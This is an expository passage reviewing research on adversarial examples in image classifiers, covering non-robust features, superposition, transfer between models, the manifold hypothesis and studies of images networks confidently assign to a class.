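4. Label the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, it now looks mislabelled.
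5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on unperturbed images with their correct labels.

| Training images | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result with the fixed rule is more surprising. If the rule labels every dog picture in the new training set "cat", a network that relied on the visible animal would label every dog in the test set a cat, and its accuracy would be close to zero. The new network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something else from the perturbed images that also holds for normal ones.

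In Ilyas's interpretation, the perturbations contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class. These patterns predict labels on new images, so they cannot be chance regularities of one training set or defects of one network. The network has therefore learned something true of the data, but neither the data nor the loss specifies that people want it to ignore such patterns. This interpretation places the fault in the training task rather than the network, and it fits the general claim that a low average loss does not guarantee that a network has learned the intended rule. It does not require the network to behave arbitrarily off the manifold.

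A further experiment supports this interpretation. Ilyas's group used an adversarially trained network to rebuild the training images so that they kept, as far as possible, only the features that this network used. A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images was somewhat robust. Li's group later repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a stronger set of attacks, called AutoAttack, and found a robust accuracy of about 12% at an L-infinity limit of 4/255. Removing non-robust features in this way therefore removes only a small part of the weakness.

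### Other readings of the relabelling experiment

The online journal *Distill* published a discussion of these results in 2019. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh measured how much of the visible content had leaked into the random-target labels, since a perturbation can also slightly strengthen robust features of the target class. He found that leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy. It can't explain the result with the fixed rule, where the visible content points to the wrong class. Goh also noted that the definition admits features that combine a useful robust pattern with a useless fragile one. An attacker can reverse such a feature by changing only the useless part. But a network trained on perturbations of useless patterns would fail on normal images, so the experiment indicates that at least some fragile patterns are useful by themselves.

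Preetum Nakkiran, another participant, built adversarial perturbations that do not transfer to other networks, and found that a new network could not learn a good classifier from them. Ilyas's group accept that such examples exist and that non-robust features don't explain all adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the unexplained ones "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

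*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* interprets the experiment geometrically, for two classes. Real images lie at height 0. The first network's boundary runs below the cat images at height −ε and above the guacamole images at height +ε, and the network labels anything above the boundary a cat. The attack moves the cat images down to −2ε, where the network labels them "guacamole", and the guacamole images up to +2ε, where it labels them "cat". If the second network also places its boundary a distance ε from its training images, the boundary is at −2ε + ε = −ε where the cat images were and at 2ε − ε = +ε where the guacamole images were. The second network then has the same boundary as the first, so it classifies normal images correctly.

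This arithmetic works only if the second boundary stays less than 2ε from the shifted images. If it were farther away, it would pass above the real cats, and the network would mislabel them. This reading also differs from Ilyas's on what the second network learns. In the flat version, all real images have the same height, so height does not predict their class. The second network classifies them correctly because the first network had learned the classes and the attack encoded that information in the heights of the shifted images. Ilyas's group got similar results when the second network had a different architecture, which rules out copying of the first network's weights but not of its answers. Shamir and colleagues say that their reading need not contradict the feature account, and the two agree if real images of different classes differ slightly in height.

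Another test of whether non-robust features are real is whether they help with anything besides predicting labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt CIFAR-10 images to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They trained networks on these images without labels, using three methods: recognising two altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by that of the same method with normal images. The lowest ratio across these methods and ordinary labelled training was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Li's group concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

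That conclusion counts against the claim that these patterns are as much a part of the images as ears and tails are, so that any good learner would pick them up. It doesn't refute Ilyas's weaker claim, which was only that the patterns predict the label.

### Features that share the same units

Superposition is a more recent explanation, based on how networks store what they have learned. In this literature a feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of fur, that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its units' outputs. A layer with d units has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. If it represents more than d features, some directions must overlap, and the features are in superposition. For directions of length 1, the value that the network reads for feature j is

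aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j,

where aᵢ is how strongly feature i is present and vᵢ is its direction. The second term is interference. On natural images most features are absent, so the interference is small and the saving in units costs little. An attacker can activate many features slightly at once. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the reading of the target by 0.5, ten times as much as raising the target itself by 0.05.

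This is the same sum as in the linearity argument, with overlaps in place of weights. Superposition also gives a reason for the many small weights, which linearity alone does not. They let the network represent more features, and training on average loss penalises interference only as often as the training data cause it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. In these networks, changing superposition affected robustness, and vice versa. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability at the stage where features shared a line in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of stored features, and in one pair of networks, the average interference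 was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction in a real image network, ResNet18, and only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's outputs from a few features at a time. The autoencoders worked better on networks adversarially trained against larger perturbations, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial training would also produce this result if it made the network drop its non-robust features, since fewer features need less room. In that case, the reduced superposition could be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause.

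Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated which perturbation should work best and compared it with the one an attack found. Their inputs contained numerical evidence for each of k classes, the correct answer was the class with the most evidence, and a linear network had to pass this evidence through fewer than k units. Because the rule is explicit, they could check that a perturbation had not changed the correct answer. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual perturbations (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular) was 0.97 with 6 classes and 2 units, and 0.92 with 90 classes and 30 units. This close agreement was to be expected, because the best perturbation in a linear network is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and the attack follows a gradient. They report that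 attacks on image classifiers with an added narrow layer also show the predicted structure. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

### Transfer between models

An explanation of adversarial examples should also account for why a perturbation made for one network so often fools another. Concentration of measure doesn't do this, because its bounds apply to each classifier separately.

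The linear account explains transfer better. If a perturbation matches the signs of one model's weights, it also shifts a second model's score, by an amount that depends on how many of the signs agree. Suppose all the weights have the same size and 60% of them agree in sign. The second score then shifts by 20% of the maximum. In the earlier case with 10,000 inputs, that is a shift of 2, compared with about 0.1 for random noise. Modest similarity is therefore enough for transfer, and Goodfellow and colleagues presented linearity as the first explanation of it. But linearity doesn't explain why the two models' weights should be similar.

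Non-robust features can explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data can learn the same predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50 and labelled by the fixed rule. The architectures that then classified normal images most accurately were also the ones most often fooled by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's result is consistent with this explanation, since his perturbations did not transfer and a new network learned nothing useful from them. If "adversarial bugs" are specific to one set of weights, they should not transfer either.

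Stevinson and colleagues propose that correlations in the data determine which features overlap in superposition, so networks trained on similar data acquire similar interference. In their artificial task, the rate at which adversarial examples transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike.

These last two explanations both attribute transfer to the data, so they are hard to distinguish by testing transfer between ordinary classifiers. Comparing networks trained on the same images by different methods is a more demanding test. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Correlations among the pixels cannot explain this difference, because they were the same for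 all the networks. If interference is the cause, its pattern must also depend on what the network was trained to do.

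## Whether adversarial examples lie off the manifold

Unlike explanations based on linearity, non-robust features or superposition, the manifold explanation requires an adversarial perturbation to take the image off the data manifold. Researchers test this by splitting a perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, so they need to know which directions run along the manifold at a given image.

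For photographs, researchers use a stand-in for the unknown manifold, often an autoencoder. This is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of k numbers (its latent code), and the decoder turns the code back into an image. The images that the decoder can produce form a surface of at most k dimensions. The test then has three steps:

1. Encode the image, change one number of the code slightly, decode it, and record how the picture changes. Do this for each of the k numbers. The recorded changes span the directions along the surface.
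2. Find an adversarial perturbation d for the image.
3. Project d onto the recorded directions. The projection is the on-manifold part, and the rest of d is the off-manifold part.

Researchers can also change the data to fit the model that stands in for the manifold. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a dataset that replaces each ImageNet photograph with a generative network's closest imitation, so the manifold is known exactly. But the dataset then contains generated images instead of photographs.

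### Why the gradient might point off the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele argued in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) that ordinary attacks should leave the manifold. Suppose training has made the loss constant along the manifold around some image. Then a small step in any direction t along the manifold doesn't change the loss, so ∇L · t = 0 for every such t. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the manifold, and an attack that follows it leaves the manifold at a right angle.

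The loss must be exactly constant along the manifold to guarantee that its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold. Let a two-class network's score for the correct class be s = 10 + a + z near some image, where a is the position along the manifold and z the distance off it. The loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), is about 0.000045 at the image, and a step of 0.1 along the manifold changes it by less than 0.000005, so it is constant for practical purposes. But the gradient of the loss is a multiple of the gradient of s, which is at 45° to the manifold. A very low loss is nearly flat in every direction, so its flatness along the manifold does not determine which way the gradient points.

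Stutz and colleagues therefore also measured how far adversarial examples lie from the manifold. They made a dataset called FONTS by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces by known amounts. For each adversarial example, they searched for the closest image that this process could produce with the same letter and typeface. It was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold almost perpendicularly. They found the same on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, where they approximated the manifold with the flat surface through each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

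A random perturbation would also be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. With letter and typeface fixed, the FONTS surface has six dimensions in a space of 784, and a random vector has about 99.6% of its length perpendicular to such a surface. For the 50 neighbours, the figure is about 97%. The near-perpendicular angle alone is therefore not evidence that networks are especially weak off the manifold.

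### Comparison with random perturbations

Adi Shamir's group made this comparison in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its on-manifold part. For a random vector in n dimensions and a surface of k dimensions, this ratio is about √(n/k). They also applied the on-manifold part alone and measured how much of the full perturbation's change in the class scores it produced.

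| Images | n | k | Ratio for random vectors | Ratio for adversarial perturbations | Share of the effect from the on-manifold part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 2% |

Adversarial perturbations point mostly off the stand-in, since a ratio above 1.41 means an angle of more than 45°. But CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where they point off it more than random vectors do. On MNIST, the 16 on-manifold directions hold about 7% of a perturbation's squared length, compared with 2% of a random vector's, so the network is more sensitive to an average direction along this stand-in than to an average direction off it.

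The last column adds little to this. If a network is roughly linear near the image and the attack follows its gradient, each part's share of the effect equals its share of the squared length. The ratios then give shares of 7%, 3% and 3%, close to what Shamir and colleagues measured.

They then ran separate attacks that could move only along the stand-in or only off it. The off-manifold attacks had to go 1% to 3% farther than unrestricted ones. The on-manifold attacks had to go 3.6 times as far on MNIST, 6.2 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times on ImageNet. These factors nearly equal the ratios in the table, which they would match exactly if the network were linear. So the results mostly reflect the fact that almost all directions lead off the stand-in, and the network is about as sensitive in those directions as in the others.

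That is still a defect. A classifier has to respond to some movement along the manifold, because the correct label varies there. Classifying real images doesn't require it to respond to movement off the manifold, and a classifier that ignored such movement would have a ratio of 1.

The on-manifold and off-manifold parts also looked different. When an attack turned an 8 into a 2, the on-manifold part darkened the strokes that close the loops. When another turned a plane into a ship, the on-manifold part coloured the grass blue, like the sea. The off-manifold parts looked like noise. These are selected pictures, but they suggest that the autoencoder had found directions that change an image's content.

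### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Classifiers also make errors on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues searched for these errors by changing an image's latent code, instead of its pixels, to raise the classifier's loss on the decoded image. To keep the true label fixed, they trained a separate generative model for each class, so that the model for 8s should produce only 8s. They found on-manifold adversarial examples in every dataset, though these were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

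They then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often. Stutz's group concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are simply test errors found by a search. The link between test error and the success of on-manifold attacks was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative models were less accurate.

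This result is better evidence for the manifold explanation than the angles are, because it can't be explained just by there being more directions off the manifold than along it. If most ordinary adversarial examples were the same errors as those on the manifold, extra data should have made the ordinary ones rarer too.

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) found a similar separation when they trained networks against each kind of attack. The table gives the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10.

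| Training | Unperturbed images | Ordinary attack | Attack on the latent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Against ordinary attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| Against latent-code attacks | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| Against both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

Training against one kind of attack gave little or no protection from the other. Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation from a simplified model with two normally distributed classes. In this model, adversarial training amounts to fitting data that vary more than the real data. In a direction with variance λ, the variance grows by the factor

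1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ)),

where L is a constant that gets smaller as the attacker's limit gets larger. If Lλ is 100, the variance grows by 2%. If Lλ is 1, it grows 2.6-fold. Adversarial training therefore prepares the model mainly for directions in which real data hardly vary.

Their main conclusion, though, is that on-manifold attacks are stronger, which seems to contradict Shamir's results. The latent-code attacks can't settle this because they don't limit how far the pixels may change. Even so, ordinary attacks did more damage to ordinarily trained networks on MNIST and ImageNet.

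In a second, fairer experiment, Xiao's group gave two attacks on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network the same L2 limit. They confined one attack to the 500 principal directions in which images of the class vary most and the other to the 500 in which they vary least. The first attack reduced accuracy from 92% to 12% and the second reduced it to 22%, compared with 5% for an unrestricted attack.

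This is compatible with Shamir's finding. Xiao's group compared equal numbers of directions, while Shamir's group compared 128 on-manifold directions with the 2,944 others. Each high-variance direction can be slightly more damaging even though the other directions do more damage in total. Nearest-neighbour methods also estimate that the manifold has only 13 to 26 dimensions, so many of the 500 flat directions used to approximate it may lead off it. Xiao's experiment does rule out the view that only directions with almost no variance are dangerous.

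### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) invented a task whose data manifold is known exactly, so they did not need to approximate it. One class consists of all points at distance 1 from the origin in 500 dimensions, and the other of all points at distance 1.3. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. It made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

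They then ran projected gradient descent, but after each step they rescaled the point to its original distance from the origin. This kept the point on its sphere, so its true label could not change. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. On-manifold adversarial examples can thus lie near typical points even when errors are too rare to show up in a very large test set.

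Gilmer and colleagues proved that this is nearly unavoidable on the sphere. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and d the average distance from a random point on it to the nearest error. For any classifier, d is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The proof starts from a known result about which error set of a given size lies farthest from the other points on average. It is a cap, the piece of the sphere beyond a flat cut. Any one coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that holds a share μ of the sphere therefore begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the equator, and in high dimensions nearly every point is close to the equator. This is concentration of measure again, applied within the manifold.

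When n = 500 and the error rate is 1%, the nearest error is at most about 0.10 away. Doubling that distance requires an error rate of about one in 600,000. Gilmer's group trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to the maximum for that rate.

A simpler network shows how so few errors can be so widespread. It squares its hidden units' inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

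α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. It classifies every point correctly only if each α lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. A random point spreads its length over all the coordinates, so the sum depends mostly on the average α, and values that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can instead move the point towards a coordinate whose α is wrong. After training on a million points, well over half of the coefficients were outside the correct range, yet the estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower. When the researchers started the network with only correct coefficients, further training lowered the average loss but created adversarial examples. With a fresh sample at every training step, the network did reach a perfect solution.

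The spheres disprove the claim that adversarial examples always lie off the manifold. But they are a poor model of photographs, because 499 of the 500 directions at any point run along the manifold. The attack found no errors in spaces of 90 or fewer dimensions. A distance of 0.18 is also not tiny for this task, since the surface halfway between the spheres is only 0.15 from each.

Gilmer's group also showed that the theorem does not carry over to MNIST. A flat cut across the leading principal component can separate 1% of the digits from the rest and still lie an average of 6.59 from the digits. A convolutional network with a test error of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average, closer than its test error required. A cut across a low-variance direction separated only 0.01% of the digits but lay just 0.084 away on average, much like the tilted boundaries of Tanay and Griffin.

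### Curves that cross themselves

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) created a task closer to vision. Each of their Squiggles images shows a curve in 60 by 60 pixels, and the network must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A known formula turns a latent code into 100 points on the curve and then into pixels, so the images lie on a surface of at most 200 dimensions in a 3,600-dimensional space. A program can compute the correct label for any code.

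Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million images, and its test accuracy was 98.75%. An attack on the pixels with an L2 limit of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. Attacks on the latent code reduced it only to 94.8%, which is about 94% fewer errors than under the pixel attack. The limits on pixels and codes use different units, but a larger limit on the code would not have helped the attacker, because accuracy rose again beyond the most damaging of the nine sizes they tried. Large changes to the code often changed the correct label too, and could make the curve easier to classify.

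The remaining on-manifold errors were also more understandable. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each code would have to move before the correct label changed. About 53% of ordinary test errors were within the smallest distance they tried, compared with 6% of all images. On-manifold adversarial errors tended to be near the true boundary too, often on curves that people would find ambiguous. Errors from the pixel attack were no closer to the boundary than typical images, and often involved an obvious crossing.

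Kindermans and Staats next added random noise to every training image, with a typical L2 length of 4.8, so that small perturbations became part of the training distribution. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose to 92.84%. They attribute about 92% of the successful attacks on the original network to leaving the manifold. This attribution is less certain than the comparison of the two attacks, because noise training makes a network less sensitive in nearly all directions and so should also help if the cause is linearity or non-robust features. They expect the method to need much more data as the number of pixels grows.

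Their result differs from Gilmer's partly because of the number of dimensions. In the theorem, the sphere is itself the manifold, so the n in √n depends on the manifold's own dimension, and the theorem guarantees close errors only when that dimension is large. On a sphere in 26 dimensions, a classifier with a 1% error rate could have an average distance of nearly half the radius from a point to the nearest error. If the manifold of photographs has so few dimensions, this geometry doesn't force on-manifold errors to be close. Photographs don't lie on a sphere, so this is only a rough guide.

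### How much depends on the stand-in

A larger stand-in counts more directions as on-manifold. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network were equally sensitive in all 3,072 directions. The results would then depend only on the stand-in's dimension:

| Dimension of the stand-in | On-manifold share of the squared length | Extra distance for an on-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.8% | 10.9 times |
| 128 | 4.2% | 4.9 times |
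| 216 | 7.0% | 3.8 times |
| 500 | 16.3% | 2.5 times |

In every row, most of the perturbation lies off the manifold, but the size of the on-manifold part varies. For ImageNet-sized photographs, Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the manifold has about 20 or 45 dimensions, depending on the method, whereas Shamir's autoencoder used 3,584. If the manifold has 45 dimensions and the network is equally sensitive in every direction, an on-manifold attack would have to go about 58 times as far as an unrestricted one. Real networks can be more sensitive along the manifold than this assumes, as Bordt's group found with generated digits.

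The images also lie off the stand-in. In Shamir's CIFAR-10 experiment, the average L2 distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88, while an ordinary attack needed a perturbation of only about 0.3. (Shamir's group also report a mean squared error that implies a much smaller distance, about 0.55, but even that is larger than the perturbation.) Camera noise that shifts each of the 3,072 values by one level out of 255 moves an image by about 0.22, which is close to the size of the attack. An adversarial example is therefore not unusually far from the surface, and it differs from a noisy photograph mainly in the direction of the shift.

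Newer studies mostly measure a network's internal representation of an image (its embedding) rather than the pixels. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that, in models trained on images and text together, adversarial inputs shift embeddings into directions that normal data rarely use. This fits the off-manifold view, but the network may have produced much of the shift while processing the image. *NatADiff* (2025) presents natural-looking images that a diffusion model generated to fool a classifier. In two-dimensional maps of the classifier's features, these images cluster between the true class and the class the attacker wanted. Because they were generated rather than made by slightly perturbing existing photographs, they are evidence about the errors that remain on or near the manifold.

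When perturbations are too small to see, an attacker on an ordinarily trained image network can do almost as well using only off-manifold directions as using any direction. On-manifold attacks usually need larger changes, and the errors they cause behave like test errors, in that more data can reduce them. The on-manifold and off-manifold contributions need not add up to the total. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) splits the risk under attack into ordinary risk, on-manifold risk, off-manifold risk and a further term, and shows that one cannot drop this last term in general. The contributions also change with training. According to *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), robust models resist random noise off the manifold better than noise along it.

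This evidence supports the manifold explanation's claim about where adversarial examples lie, but only partly supports its claim about why they exist. A linear function with random weights would give ratios close to Shamir's even if the manifold had no influence. Shamir and colleagues also suggest that non-robust features could occupy the same off-manifold directions. The Squiggles result and the separate behaviour of the two kinds of error in Stutz's and Xiao's experiments are harder to explain by the number of off-manifold directions.

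## How much of input space a network assigns to a class

An attack on a photograph searches only images close to it. But a classifier returns probabilities for every possible array of pixel values, including ones that look like static, and it can give one class a high probability even for those.

### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a network classifies with near certainty although people see no object in them. For each class, they kept the image to which the network had given the highest probability of that class so far. They repeatedly altered one of these images at random and used the result to replace the kept image in any class where it scored higher. One version altered the pixels directly, starting from static. Another altered a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which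 tends to give regular patterns.

Both versions fooled LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, with a median confidence of 99.99% by 200 generations. AlexNet, which classifies ImageNet photographs, was harder to fool by changing pixels. Its median confidence was 21.6% after 20,000 generations, though the search passed 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. Evolving formulas instead of pixels brought the median to 88.1% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. Nguyen's group also used gradient ascent on the pixels to raise a class's probability, which gave mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence.

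Many of the patterns contained some part or colour of the object. The "baseball", for example, had red stitching on a white background. The patterns often repeated such a part many times, and erasing the extra copies slightly lowered the network's confidence. The network seems to add up evidence from parts whether or not the parts form an object. Different networks use some of the same evidence. Two copies of AlexNet with different starting weights gave the same label to about 64% of the images. AlexNet also gave the intended label to 21% of the images made for GoogLeNet, a network with a different design.

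Nguyen and colleagues explain these results by noting that a classifier estimates the probability of each label given the image, not the probability of the image itself. Suppose a two-class linear classifier gives typical cat photographs a score of 5, which corresponds to a cat probability of 99.3%. Any image with a score of 20 then gets a probability of 99.9999998%, whether or not it looks like a cat. Confidence depends on the distance from the decision boundary, and an image can be far from both the boundary and every training example.

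An obvious remedy is to add the fooling images to the training data as a class of their own. This did not help LeNet, even after 15 rounds, when the new class made up a quarter of the training set. For AlexNet, the median confidence of new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with formulas into the new class. It had apparently learned to detect images made with formulas, whether or not they showed an object.

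### Measuring the set of accepted images

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how large the set of such images is. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

{ x in [0,1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > p₀ },

the set of all valid images to which the network gives that class with a probability above p₀. They set p₀ to 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet. To sample the set, they start from an image of uniformly random pixels, climb the gradient of the class's log-probability, clip any pixel value that leaves the valid range, and stop as soon as the probability passes p₀. They repeat this up to a million times.

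They describe the resulting collection of images with two measures of dimension. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the principal components:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is k. If one direction has variance 9 and another has variance 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance is in one direction.

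The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates a surface's dimension using only the distances from each sample to its two closest neighbours. On a surface of d dimensions, the median ratio of the larger distance to the smaller is 2 to the power 1/d, so it is 2 on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. Nearest-neighbour estimates are too low in high dimensions, so Salvatore's group report theirs as lower bounds for networks.

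| Network | Input dimensions | Participation ratio: network | Participation ratio: real images | Two neighbours: network | Two neighbours: real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images, "cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| Standard ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
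| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They conclude that networks confidently assign a class to exponentially many images that people would not put in that class.

CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, has no fixed classes, so the set contains every image whose similarity to a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" is at least 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. This threshold is strange because real photographs reach only about 0.3 with vague captions, and static already reaches about 0.25. The set therefore leaves out most ordinary photographs of the thing described. A control using the caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" gave a dimension indistinguishable from that for real captions. So CLIP matches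 static to nonsense as readily as to bedrooms, which also suggests that the measured dimension has little to do with the concept.

### Distance to a high-dimensional ellipsoid

In Salvatore's explanation of adversarial examples, the set for each class fills so much of the space that every image is close to it. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

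(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term is the distance in directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The second is how far the random image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the remaining directions. Their example has semi-axes spread evenly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. For D = 3,072, the formula gives:

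| Dimension of the ellipsoid | First term | Second term | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 509 | 0 | 22.6 |
| 250 | 470 | 0 | 21.7 |
| 1,000 | 345 | 0 | 18.6 |
| 2,000 | 179 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 3,060 | 2 | 11 | 3.6 |
| 3,072 | 0 | 11 | 3.3 |

Salvatore and colleagues give a squared distance of about 50 for the full-dimensional case, while the formula gives 11. The formula underestimates the distance because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere of radius R, whereas a random image lies furthest outside the ellipsoid along its short axes. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid gives about 51.

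A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is small compared with the 22.6 between two random images. But an ordinary attack on a CIFAR-10 photograph needs a distance of only about 0.3, so high dimension alone doesn't bring the ellipsoid close enough to explain adversarial examples. The formula also gives nearly the same distance for 20 dimensions as for 250, so on this model a network could keep almost all of the distance without closely matching the dimension of real photographs.

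### Eighteen networks compared

If high dimension causes the fragility, the sets of inputs that more robust networks assign to a class should be lower-dimensional and farther from random images. Salvatore's group tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers from a public ranking of robust networks. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio fell and the squared distance from random images rose from nearly zero to about 600. ImageNet networks showed the same trends. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks still had a participation ratio of about 250 and a two-neighbour estimate of at least 150.

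The dimension doesn't fall steadily. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and its samples looked like noise. A network with a robust accuracy of 71% produced some samples recognisable as a horse, a dog and a deer, from classes with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Another network, at 60%, produced recognisable dogs and horses at ratios of about 300. These pictures are interesting because nothing in the search itself favours images that look like animals. But the resemblance is limited, since the main directions of variation in the robust networks' samples were hardly more similar to those of real photographs than would be expected by chance.

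This evidence is all correlational. Salvatore and colleagues point out that nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension, which makes the correlation more impressive, but training for robustness changes many properties of a network. Lower dimension could be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause. Testing the causal claim would require reducing the dimension by some other means and seeing whether robust accuracy rises.

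### The influence of the starting noise

The sampling method causes a more serious problem. Each search starts from static and stops as soon as the network assigns the image to the class with high confidence. If a tiny change is enough, the final image is still almost entirely static. A collection of such images therefore has the same dimension as static, whatever the shape of the set of images the network puts in the class.

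The participation ratio of N images of pure static in D dimensions is about ND/(N + D). This is less than D because the sample is finite. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of bias. For a million images of static, the ratio is about 3,063 in CIFAR-10's input space and 130,800 in ImageNet's. The standard networks' figures were about 3,060 and over 130,000.

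Salvatore's appendices support the same conclusion. The variances of the standard networks' samples cluster around 0.1, close to the 1/12 (0.083) of uniform static, and the samples have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. Salvatore and colleagues take this as evidence that the set itself spreads equally in all directions. But the samples would also look like this if the searches had barely changed their starting images.

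This also means that the two predictions aren't independent. Suppose a search replaces a share of each starting image with a pattern, and the patterns vary in only ten directions but have the same total variance as static. The dimension and the distance then follow from that share, without any network in the calculation:

| Share of the static replaced | Squared distance moved | Participation ratio |
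|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3,072 |
| 10% | 5 | 2,940 |
| 25% | 32 | 760 |
| 50% | 128 | 40 |
| 100% | 512 | 10 |

The distance is still informative, because a robust network requires larger changes to static before it becomes confident. But one would expect that from robustness, and the fall in dimension may just reflect the larger changes.

The confidence threshold adds to the effect. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks often give 95% or more. With a 90% threshold, the search on a robust network therefore has to find inputs that get higher confidence than a typical photograph. Setting the threshold at each network's usual confidence would make the comparison fairer.

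The appendices address only part of this. One check measured the distance to the "truck" set from photographs instead of static. These distances were slightly shorter than those from static and strongly correlated with them across networks, so the distance result doesn't depend on starting from static. The researchers report no dimension for these samples. A better test of dimension would let each search keep moving at random inside the set until the final image no longer depended on the starting one.

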